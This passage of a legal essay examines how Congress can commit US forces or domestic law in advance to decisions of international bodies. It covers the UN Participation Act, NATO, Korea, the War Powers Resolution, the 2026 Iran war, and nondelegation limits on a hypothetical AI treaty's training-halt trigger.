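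In the summer of 1945, senators disagreed over who should approve the American agreement. Some wanted a treaty, which would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Harry Truman wrote from the Potsdam conference that he would ask both houses for legislation, and the Senate then approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Congress enacted Section 6 in December.

Under 22 USC 287d, the president may negotiate one or more agreements with the UN Security Council specifying the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and the facilities and help that the United States will offer, including rights of passage (govinfo). Congress must approve each agreement by an act or joint resolution. Once it has done so, the president "shall not be deemed to require the authorization of the Congress" to supply those forces on the Council's call (OpenJurist, *22 USC 287d*).

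The president's power under section 6 covers only action under Article 42, so neither a Council recommendation nor an ally's request activates it. It also covers only the forces in the agreement. The section's closing proviso, which appears in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), rules out reading it as permission to send more, apart from a separate provision on noncombatant personnel that Congress added in 1949. Section 6 allows the president to act but does not require him to, so a president who refused a call might put the United States in breach of its agreement but would not violate the section.

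The United States, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, can veto a call for troops, and its representative there follows the president's instructions. The Council therefore cannot call for American troops against the president's wishes. If Congress committed forces in advance, it would be giving up its later vote mainly to the president and only to a small extent to foreign governments.

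Burton Wheeler, a Democratic senator from Montana, argued during the 1945 debate that even this gave away the power to declare war, because one man could take the country into a conflict Congress had never considered. Much as Lodge had, he proposed requiring Congress to authorize each use of the forces, but the Senate rejected his amendment by 65 votes to 9.

The majority relied partly on a distinction between war and policing. The Foreign Relations Committee had reported that enforcement action on the Council's order would be international action to preserve peace, not an act of war, and so would not affect Congress's power to declare war. This is persuasive for a few battalions separating two weak armies, but much less for a campaign against a large state that fights back. Supporters had a better argument in the agreement itself, which let Congress keep the listed force small and so limit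 the wars in which a president could use it. They also pointed out that other countries could not rely on a force that needed a new vote each time.

A German court would probably reject this scheme for the reasons that count against blanket Bundestag approval. No US court has ruled on section 6, and the lopsided vote against Wheeler is the best evidence that Congress considered the scheme constitutional.

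Disagreement among the great powers, not US constitutional law, kept section 6 from coming into use. The Security Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, to propose general principles for the forces. The committee reported in April 1947 with many points unresolved. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute forces of equal size and composition. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, which would have let the United States supply mainly ships and aircraft. They also disagreed about where to base the forces and how soon they would go home after an operation. The talks had stalled by the summer of 1948, and no country has concluded an Article 43 agreement since. Section 5 of the same Act, which lets presidents impose economic sanctions that the Council orders, needs no special agreement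 and has seen much more use.

### How NATO avoided the question

When the United States negotiated the North Atlantic Treaty in 1948 and 1949, the European governments wanted a promise as firm as the Treaty of Brussels, in which several of them had just agreed to give an attacked member all the military help in their power. Leading senators would not accept such a promise. Under Article 5 of the final text, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each owes only "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. Article 11 adds that the members will carry out the treaty in accordance with their respective constitutional processes.

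Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that, under the North Atlantic Treaty, an attack on an ally would not automatically put the United States at war, and that only Congress could declare war. The Foreign Relations Committee reported that the treaty did not change the division of power between the president and Congress. The Senate approved the treaty in July 1949 by 82 votes to 13.

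This wording doesn't specify how much help the United States must give or who in the US government decides. A president who thinks he can act alone may do so, and a senator who thinks Congress must vote first can say that the treaty preserves that vote. The allies have relied less on the text than on the US troops stationed in Europe, whom an attacker would have to fight from the start. Congress has legislated on withdrawal from the treaty but has never passed a general authorization to use force under Article 5.

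### Truman and Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The same day, the Security Council called for an end to the fighting and asked members to assist the UN. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it could not use its veto. On 27 June Truman announced that US air and naval forces would support the South, and later that day the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack. US ground troops followed within days. Truman never asked Congress to authorize the war, and he accepted a reporter's description of it as a police action under the United Nations.

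Section 6 could not have authorized the action, because there was no agreement for Congress to approve and the Council had recommended help instead of calling for forces under Article 42. A State Department memorandum of 3 July relied instead on the president's powers as commander in chief and in foreign relations. It listed 85 occasions on which presidents had used force without Congress, and described keeping the UN alive as an effective organization as a vital American interest. Robert Taft, a leading Republican senator, said he would vote for a resolution authorizing the war but that Truman had no right to start it alone.

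Taft had the stronger argument. Most of the 85 examples were small operations, such as landings to protect citizens, whereas the Korean War killed more than 36,000 Americans. Truman had also committed aircraft and ships before the Council recommended armed help, so its recommendation could hardly have been the source of his power. Truman's defenders reply that Congress consented in practice by funding the war and extending the draft. But the Participation Act required Congress's approval to supply troops to the UN, and Truman made a much larger commitment without it.

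### Why a treaty alone is no longer enough

Congress responded to Korea and Vietnam with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over President Richard Nixon's veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) sets out its main provisions. The Resolution recognizes the president's power to send forces into hostilities only under a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or after an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them. He must withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the action, extends the period or cannot meet because of an attack. He can take 30 more days if the troops' safety requires it.

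Section 8(a)(2) bars inferring authority to enter hostilities from a treaty unless Congress has passed legislation that specifically authorizes the use of forces and declares that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. Neither Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty nor a binding Security Council decision therefore satisfies the Resolution on its own. Congress can still authorize force in advance by passing a statute with the required words. Section 6 of the Participation Act lacks them, so a Congress that approved an Article 43 agreement today would be wise to include them in its approval.

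Congress has tied authorizations of force to Security Council decisions. In January 1991, after the Council had adopted a resolution on Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, Congress authorized President George H. W. Bush to use force under it once he had reported that peaceful means had failed. In October 2002, Congress authorized President George W. Bush to enforce "all relevant" Council resolutions on Iraq, a month before the Council adopted its last major one. Soldiers, their parents and members of Congress sued, arguing among other things that Congress had given away its war power. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the dispute was not ripe, and added that it saw no clear evidence that Congress had abandoned its power.

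Presidents have continued to cite international decisions where no such statute existed. According to The Daily Signal, the Justice Department concluded in 1995 that President Bill Clinton could send ground forces to help NATO enforce the Bosnian peace agreement, and about 20,000 troops went. The department approved the 2011 air campaign in Libya on similar reasoning, and counted the Security Council's credibility among the national interests at stake. The executive uses these decisions to support its case for force, but according to Brookings it also follows a 1989 opinion by William Barr that the UN Charter does not by itself constrain the president's power.

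### The 2001 authorization

The broadest advance authorization Congress has given does not depend on any international body. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law allowing him to use all necessary and appropriate force against nations, organisations or persons that he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. The Senate passed it 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. The White House had wanted authority to pre-empt any future terrorism, which Congress refused to give. But the law names no enemy or country and has no end date.

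Successive administrations read the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force broadly. They first applied it to al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan, and then to "associated forces", a phrase not in the text, meaning groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight. From 2014 President Barack Obama also relied on it against the Islamic State group, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq but had broken with al-Qaeda's leaders. By then administrations were using the law to justify operations in countries few members of Congress had in mind in 2001, against people who had been children when it passed.

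Supporters of this reading argue that Congress kept paying for the operations, and that the Islamic State group was the same enemy under a new name. But the statute requires a link to the attacks of 2001, and each step weakened that link. The Bundestag's equally broad mandate of November 2001 expired after a year, so the German government had to return to parliament and defend it. A president who relied on the US law never had to do this, and repealing it would take a new statute, which the president could veto.

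The executive branch has recently shifted from relying on the 2001 law authorizing military force to relying on the president's own powers. The White House's official report for 2025, *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026), cites the 2001 law for detention at Guantánamo Bay and Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, for other action.

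### Who may take the country to war?

How much an advance authorization matters depends on what a president may do without one. Scholars such as Louis Fisher and John Hart Ely argue that Congress must approve any significant use of force, apart from defence against sudden attack. They rely on Congress's power to declare war and on the drafting history. The convention of 1787 changed Congress's power from "make" war to "declare" war, which James Madison said would leave the executive free to repel sudden attacks. Supreme Court decisions from around 1800 also treat war as a matter for Congress.

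John Yoo, who served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, reads the clause more narrowly. He thinks a declaration of war settles the legal relations between two states, and that Congress controls presidents by granting or refusing money. The Justice Department takes a less sweeping position. It asks whether a president could reasonably find that force serves important national interests, and whether the expected nature, scope and duration of the operation fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense.

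Others doubt that law constrains presidents much. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department office that writes these opinions, observes that courts have never set limits here and that the effective checks are political. Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* objects that a system in which one person decides is incompatible with the Constitution's division of authority, however often presidents have acted alone.

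The same disagreement extends to UN operations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Thomas Franck and Faiza Patel argued that a police action under the Security Council is different from war and needs no declaration by Congress, while Michael Glennon maintained that the Charter had not changed the constitutional rule. Jane Stromseth took a middle position: Congress could approve limited forces in advance but would have to vote again on a major war. Her view is the best guide to what section 6 could safely cover, because it gives effect to the 1945 Act without letting an agreement about a modest contingent justify a war on the scale of Korea.

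### The 2026 war with Iran

When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Congress had not authorized it and no international body had called for it. A month later, Executive Functions' *The Second Most Consequential Unilateral Use of Force in American History* ranked the war as probably second only to Korea among those that presidents have begun without Congress.

Trump's report to Congress of 2 March cited his constitutional authority as commander in chief and chief executive, and referred to protecting US forces and defending allies, including Israel. Anderson (2026) points out in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* that Trump did not rely on the 2001 authorization, and that Congress had repealed the 2002 Iraq authorization the year before. Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) described a later State Department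 memorandum saying that the United States had acted partly at Israel's request. That request could support a claim of collective self-defence under international law, but under section 8(a)(2) it could not replace a statute.

In Fox News' *Trump's Iran strikes get legal cover* (2026), Cully Stimson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, defended the strikes as established practice, comparing them with earlier interventions such as Clinton's in Haiti. In *Are Trump's strikes against Iran legal?* (Berman and Cole, 2026), the law professor Steve Vladeck said that almost all past legal opinions had depended on strikes being limited and unlikely to lead to a wider conflict. Trump had called this campaign "massive and ongoing". Vladeck's objection is hard to answer even under the Justice Department's own test, because the test's limit on scope and duration was supposed to exclude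 a months-long war against a large state.

The 60-day clock ran from the March report and expired on 1 May. A ceasefire had begun in early April, and on 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that it paused the clock. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, doubted that the statute allowed this, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*. On 1 May Trump wrote that hostilities had "terminated". CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* reported that he later notified Congress that military action had restarted on 7 July.

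The Resolution has no provision for pausing the 60-day clock. If a ceasefire could restart it, a president could fight indefinitely in periods of less than 60 days. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, counted the 60 days from July, according to IBTimes UK's *The Clock Is Ticking*. Even from that later start, they ran out in early September, and the war continued without authorization.

Congress also tried to end the Iran war by vote. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to remove forces if both chambers so direct by concurrent resolution, which does not go to him for signature. On 23 June the Senate adopted such a resolution from the House by 50 votes to 48 (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*, 2026), but Trump ignored it. The vote was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces since 1973, according to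 Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026).

In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a statutory provision that let a single chamber overturn an executive decision, because Congress can make law only by passing a text through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Administrations of both parties have concluded that the same reasoning invalidates the part of the War Powers Resolution that lets Congress order forces withdrawn by concurrent resolution, which is not presented to the president. Ely argued that war is different because Congress is withholding a power it never gave, rather than taking back one it had delegated. Courts have avoided ruling on such disputes.

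A joint resolution would have the force of law, but the president can veto it. Congress passed one after the strikes on Iran in 2020 but could not override Trump's veto. A new attempt failed in the Senate by 47 to 49 on 23 July 2026. Murray reported in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that two more concurrent resolutions from the House then failed there, by 49 to 50 on 24 September and by 48 to 51 on 19 November. Tillis supported the September measure but opposed the November one, which he told CBS News was "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

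The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Anderson (2026) writes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto on their own. They have therefore tried to restrict funding. In early December, Fakti.bg's *Senate Democrats Seek to Halt Funding for War with Iran* (2026) described a proposal to bar the Pentagon from spending funds on force against Iran without authorization, with exceptions for responding to attacks and evacuating citizens. Its sponsors hoped to attach it to the spending bill Congress needed to pass by 11 December, because a president who vetoed that bill would shut down part of the government.

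## Can Congress let an international body's decision change US law?

Congress can probably make US law depend on an international body's finding, as long as Congress writes the rule that the finding activates and a US official issues the order that applies it. The law would be much harder to defend if the body wrote the rule itself, or if its decisions bound private parties without action by a US official. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a delegation of lawmaking power to an international body, so lawyers have to reason from cases about presidents and agencies and from a few lower-court rulings.

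Clause A, the halt trigger in the hypothetical AI treaty, raises the question directly, because a company in Texas can ignore the technical panel's certification unless a federal statute gives it legal effect. Congress could do so in three ways:

- The certification could itself change the law, so that training above the threshold becomes illegal as soon as the panel issues it.
- The certification could oblige a US official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, to order a stop.
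- The certification could be evidence that the official must consider before deciding whether to order a stop.

Nobody in Washington could prevent or delay an automatic ban, which is why the other members would prefer it and US judges would object to it.

### Laws that wait for an event abroad

Article I of the Constitution gives the federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court infers that Congress may not hand it to anyone else, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. From early on, however, Congress has passed laws that take effect only if something happens abroad. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Court upheld a lapsed ban on British trade that came back into force after President James Madison proclaimed that France had stopped interfering with American shipping. An 1815 statute, which Justice Neil Gorsuch cites in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), repealed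 certain extra duties whenever the president was satisfied that other countries had abolished theirs.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) is the main precedent. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, hides and a few other goods free of duty. It required the president to suspend this exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Rates that Congress had already fixed would then apply. The Court held that Congress had made the law and that the president only determined whether the event it had named had occurred. All the justices who took part upheld the tariff, but two thought the suspension provision gave away legislative power. They had a point, because deciding that a foreign duty is unreasonable takes judgement as well as observation.

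*Field* is the best precedent for a halt trigger. Congress could write the compute threshold, the length of the stop and the penalties into the statute, and have them take effect on the panel's certification. The panel would then decide only whether and when the rule applies. In all these older cases, though, the president, who answers to American voters, determined whether the event had happened. A statute that left him out would go further than *Field*.

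George W. Bush objected even to a statute that required the president to act before an international decision could trigger it. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, aimed at diamonds that finance rebel armies, was to take effect once the president certified that the World Trade Organization had granted a waiver or that the UN Security Council had made a suitable decision. When Bush signed it, he wrote that a mandatory duty to certify would raise a serious question of delegation to international bodies, and that he would treat the certification as discretionary. His worry is hard to reconcile with *Field*, because Congress had written the whole diamond law and a WTO waiver is as definite an event as a tariff in Brazil.

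### How much guidance Congress must give

When Congress delegates more than timing, courts apply the test from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). The Tariff Act of 1922 let the president raise or lower duties, within limits, to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, and an importer sued. The Court unanimously upheld the increase because Congress had laid down an intelligible principle that the president had to follow.

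The Court has enforced this requirement against Congress only twice, both times in 1935. One law let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave no standard for when to do so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" that industry groups drew up for themselves. The Court has since accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the public interest. In 2001 it added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates broad power than when it delegates power over a technical detail.

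A power to stop all large training runs in the country is broad, so Congress would be wise to define closely the grounds for the panel's decision. Two of the dangers in the hypothetical treaty, a model escaping and a model helping with a biological weapon, are fairly concrete. The third, research that outpaces testing, depends on how much testing is enough. That is a policy choice, and Congress would have to set the standard.

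After *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the nondelegation doctrine seemed about to become stricter. Congress had let the Attorney General specify how a new registration law applied to the roughly half a million sex offenders convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law 5–3. Four justices read it as requiring registration as soon as feasible, which left the Attorney General little discretion. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wished to.

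Gorsuch dissented with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. In their view, Congress itself must make the policy decisions that govern private conduct. It may let the executive fill in details, and it may make a rule's application depend on facts the executive finds. Even this stricter test would therefore permit a law like the one in *Field*, if the certification was really a finding of fact. But Gorsuch wrote about fact-finding by the executive and did not say whether a foreign panel may do it.

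The Court has not adopted the stricter test. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service in poor and remote areas. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every quarter. Critics argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, because the statute sets no fixed rate or ceiling. The Court disagreed by 6 votes to 3, finding that the statute gives enough guidance by describing which services deserve support and what counts as sufficient funding. Roberts voted with the majority this time, as did Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. A statute that defined the dangers and stated a compute threshold would give more precise guidance than the one the Court upheld.

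### Does foreign affairs make a difference?

Supporters of international triggers often rely on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he first consulted the governments of other American republics and found that a ban might help restore peace. An aircraft company charged with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Court rejected this argument 7–1. Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress may give the president wider discretion in foreign affairs than in domestic affairs.

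If this applies to every subject with an international aspect, Congress could delegate the power to carry out an AI treaty in vague terms. Gorsuch reads the case more narrowly in his 2026 concurrence. The law in that case covered one class of goods and two countries, and it required the president to find that a condition had been met. He accepts that the nondelegation doctrine may apply with less force where the president already has his own constitutional powers, but denies that this includes everything related to foreign affairs.

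Gorsuch's reading fits the facts of *Curtiss-Wright* better, and it weakens the case as support for a halt trigger. The president has his own powers to negotiate with other governments and command the armed forces, but he has no general power to give orders to American companies. The Court made that clear in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to keep production going during the Korean War. *Curtiss-Wright* does support the narrower idea that Congress may require an official to hear an international panel before acting, because Congress had required consultation with foreign governments in that case and the Court did not object.

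### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

A statute can satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and still fail to authorize a particular act. Under the major questions doctrine, an executive official who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress, not vague or general wording. The Court has used this reasoning to reject a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers, among other measures.

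*Learning Resources* concerned the president's power to impose tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" the importation of foreign property during a declared emergency. Trump relied on it to impose duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize any tariffs.

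The six justices in the majority agreed that "regulate" does not include a power to tax. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes or to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both exceptions, at least for tariffs, observing that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. The three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Neither position on foreign affairs had five votes, so the Court has not settled whether the doctrine applies to a statute that implements a security treaty.

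Congress can avoid the problem by naming the action it wants to authorize. Roberts noted that earlier tariff laws used words such as "duty", capped the tariff's rate or duration, and required an investigation or a hearing first. A halt statute could likewise refer expressly to AI training, state the threshold and limit how long a halt may last. An official who instead relied on a general emergency law after a certification would be open to the objection that defeated the tariffs.

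In Thomas's separate dissent, the limit on delegation depends on the subject. He argued that the nondelegation doctrine protects only Congress's core legislative power, meaning the power to make rules under which people can lose life, liberty or property. In his view, foreign trade falls outside that core, so Congress may freely delegate the power to set tariffs. Rules for domestic trade, enforced by fines or prison, fall inside it, and he would not let Congress delegate the power to make them, even in unambiguous words. Thomas was the justice most generous towards the president on tariffs, but he might therefore be among the strictest on an order to a domestic AI company.

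### Methyl bromide and the Montreal Protocol

The leading case on international delegation is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for amounts the treaty's parties decided to permit for critical uses. The Clean Air Act allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant such exemptions "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

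In March 2004 the parties granted the United States 8,942 metric tons of critical uses for 2005. New production and imports could supply 7,659 tons, and existing stocks would have to cover the rest. The parties also agreed that each country should take its available stocks into account. The EPA authorized the full 7,659 tons without subtracting those stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the entire American allocation. It also let other users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

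The three judges ruled unanimously for the EPA. They held that the parties' later decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The treaty contained only what Judge Raymond Randolph called an "agreement to agree" on conditions for exemptions. He compared it to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law.

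Randolph also explained that he avoided the other reading because, if the decisions were law, Congress would have delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), classifies this passage as dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts. But a week after the ruling, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that everyone seemed taken with the constitutional suggestion.

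The speed limit comparison is unfair to the environmental group because a treaty on saving fuel gives nobody the task of setting speed limits, whereas the Montreal Protocol expressly leaves decisions on critical uses to the parties. The judges also avoided a harder case because the EPA had stayed within the 7,659 tons. If it had allowed 10,000, it would have broken the ban in the treaty text, which permits exceptions only to the extent the parties decide. The court's broad wording suggests that the group would still have lost, but the court's reasoning about missing conditions would have been much less convincing.

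Congress could address part of the ruling with a clearer statute. Randolph concluded that such agreements are not the law of the land "without congressional action", and he found no evidence that Congress or the treaty parties wanted courts to enforce them. A statute declaring that a panel's certification has legal force would remove that doubt, and a court could then no longer avoid the constitutional question.

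The ozone regime also contains a stronger form of delegation that the judges did not test. The parties can make "adjustments" to the treaty's phase-out schedules without a formal amendment that each country ratifies, and Congress defined the Montreal Protocol to include them. Both sides in the case agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. If the parties modify the treaty to phase out a chemical faster, section 606 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its own schedule for that chemical, after public notice and comment. The international decision thus obliges the EPA to make a domestic rule, which companies can challenge in court.

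Congress was more careful with methyl bromide. In 1998 it told the EPA to follow the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year, and not to impose a stricter one. Adopting an existing text raises no delegation problem, because members of Congress can read what they are voting for. This approach doesn't work for an emergency trigger, because the international body's finding would not yet exist when Congress voted.

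### Drug control by a UN vote

Section 811(d)(1) of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 does adopt future international decisions, and the Act backs them with criminal penalties. Normally the government must make medical and scientific findings and follow a public procedure before it adds a drug to one of the Act's five schedules, each of which carries different controls. But if a treaty in effect on 27 October 1970 requires control of a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" placing it in whichever schedule he thinks most appropriate for meeting the obligation. The usual findings and procedures do not apply.

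The main treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. To bring a drug under the treaty, a member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) proposes a change, and the WHO assesses the drug. The WHO may recommend control if the drug is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects as drugs already listed. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then accepts or rejects the recommendation by a simple majority of those voting. The decision binds each member state when it receives notice, though a member state can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision within 90 days. The United States has one vote on the commission and no veto. In December 2020, the commission voted 27 to 25 to move cannabis out of the treaty's strictest category.

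In 2015 the commission added AH-7921, a synthetic opioid. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which acts for the Attorney General, then placed it in Schedule I, the category for drugs with no accepted medical use. The agency did not seek public comment, explaining that the treaty obliged the United States to control the drug. A majority vote abroad had thus led to criminal penalties for possessing the drug in the United States, without any vote on it in Congress.

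This is the closest existing model for a halt trigger, because the statute requires an official to act on an international decision that the United States cannot veto. The official cannot leave the drug uncontrolled but keeps some choice over which schedule to put it in. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit held that the treaty sets a minimum level of control and that the normal medical assessment still counts in choosing among the schedules that meet that minimum.

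*Touby v. United States* (1991) weakens the nondelegation argument against section 811(d)(1). In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld another part of the same Act, which lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug when it poses an imminent hazard to the public. Congress may therefore let others decide which drugs to list, even when people go to prison as a result. The World Health Organization also has a standard to apply, since it compares a drug with those already listed. But it is doubtful whether Congress can let an international body apply that standard. In *Touby*, an American official made the decision, and the statute required him to consider specific factors. The Supreme Court has never ruled on section 811(d)(1).

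Congress wrote a more cautious procedure for the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, a later treaty on drugs such as LSD and amphetamines. Before the UN commission votes, the health department must publish the proposal and take comments, and the department's recommendation binds the American delegate. If the commission adds a drug that existing US controls do not cover adequately, the government can contest the decision internationally or begin the normal domestic procedure. Meanwhile, it applies only the minimum controls that the treaty requires. This process gives companies and doctors a hearing, but it takes weeks or months, and clause A allows only 24 hours.

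### Is an international body like a private company?

Some critics rely on a stricter version of the nondelegation doctrine, which applies when Congress delegates power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It described this as delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could use the power against their competitors. Such a law is invalid even if Congress gives the private group guidance. Private groups may still take part in regulation if a public agency stays in charge. The Court allowed Congress to make tobacco rules depend on a vote of the growers, and to let coal producers propose prices that a federal commission could change.

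*Consumers' Research* applied this distinction in 2025. A private non-profit company calculates how much money the telephone and internet fund will need, and its figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court found no unlawful delegation because the company works under the FCC, which can reject or revise its figures. This suggests that a trigger statute could let a panel's certification take effect after a few hours unless a named US official rejects it. The US government would then have to act to prevent a halt, but the decision would remain with an accountable official.

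A UN commission does not fit the private category well, because its members are governments acting under a treaty the Senate approved, and it has no profits to protect. Critics answer that it is not part of the US government either, and that the Attorney General cannot overrule it as the FCC can overrule the company. An AI treaty could also raise the worry about competitors again. If experts from states with rival AI industries sat on the panel, an American company might argue that its competitors had shut it down.

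### The Appointments Clause

Article II of the Constitution requires the president to appoint federal officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint lesser officers without it. The Supreme Court treats people as officers if they hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority under US law. Members of an international panel are not appointed this way. John Yoo made this objection in 1998 against the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into private American chemical plants.

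Members of an international body are usually said to fall outside the Appointments Clause because they hold office under a treaty and exercise the authority of an international organisation. That reasoning suits an inspector who reports to his own headquarters, but it is less convincing for a panel whose certification makes conduct criminal, because only a US statute can give the certification that effect. If a properly appointed American official issues the order, that official has exercised the power. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), however, the Court objected to patent judges whose final decisions no Senate-confirmed superior could review. By analogy, an official who must sign whatever the panel sends might not be enough. Congress could address this by letting the official refuse a certification that is forged, exceeds the panel's powers or rests on an obvious error.

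The 1988 free trade agreement with Canada let panels of trade experts from both countries replace US courts in reviewing certain import duties. In case courts found the panels' binding force unconstitutional, Congress included a fallback in the implementing statute that allowed the president to accept the panels' decisions and order agencies to comply. President Ronald Reagan accepted all such decisions in advance. Later challenges ended without a ruling on the merits, so no court has tested the fallback. It would at least leave the final legal act to an elected president.

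### Should judges treat international bodies differently?

Julian Ku, a law professor and leading critic of international delegations, argues that courts should examine them more strictly than domestic ones. An agency such as the EPA answers to a president who appoints its head and a Congress that sets its budget. International officials depend on many governments, and Americans cannot vote these officials out. Ku concludes that international bodies lack democratic legitimacy, and that Congress cannot supply it by bypassing the Constitution's normal structure. John McGinnis, another law professor, adds that voters follow events in Geneva less closely than those in Washington, so they cannot easily punish politicians for a bad delegation.

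*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, replies that the nondelegation doctrine concerns what power Congress gives away, and that a power does not become more legislative because its recipient is foreign. The note also doubts that international bodies are harder to control. Members can leave or withhold support, and politicians who expect an organisation to drift from their preferences can refuse to delegate to it. The note argues that voters do not need to understand the organisation, because they can punish the senators and president who accepted the treaty.

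The note's other main argument is that states sometimes need to bind themselves to solve a common problem. Its example is the methyl bromide ban, where the parties could not agree beforehand on which uses to exempt, so they agreed on who would decide later. If American courts refuse to give effect to such decisions, other countries have less reason to trust an American promise. A halt trigger would also bind states to solve a common problem, because each member would stop training only if it expected the others to stop.

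Ku's argument from legitimacy is weakest where a US official issues the final order under a detailed statute, because the official is accountable to the president and the courts, and Congress has voted on the rule. The argument would also count against much of the modern federal government, which, as the *Harvard Law Review* note points out, has many agencies and already looks quite unlike the structure Ku wants to preserve. Critics have also not said what stricter test judges should apply. Curtis Bradley makes the more modest proposal that courts should presume an international decision has no direct domestic force unless Congress gives it some. Congress could still create a trigger, but it would have to say so openly.

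The note's argument is weakest on presidential control. It relies on the methyl bromide exemptions to show that presidents keep enough control, but those exemptions needed the consent of every party, including the United States. The drug commission decides by majority, and no government could overrule the experts on the hypothetical AI panel. The note also compares international bodies with independent federal agencies, whose leaders presidents could not freely dismiss. The Supreme Court has become less tolerant of such limits on dismissal, beginning with a 2010 case and more sharply since 2020. A panel that can halt American companies against the president's wishes is therefore harder to defend now than when the note appeared.

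## Can European parliaments commit money to future international calls?

European parliaments already commit money to future international calls. Their largest commitment of this kind is to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, to which Germany has promised up to €190 billion. In an emergency, one official of the fund can require Germany to pay part of that money within seven days. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the promise because it has a fixed maximum and because the Bundestag votes on the loans that might lead to such a demand. The Court would almost certainly reject a funding trigger that had no maximum and that other states could activate over Germany's objection.

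### How the ESM calls in capital

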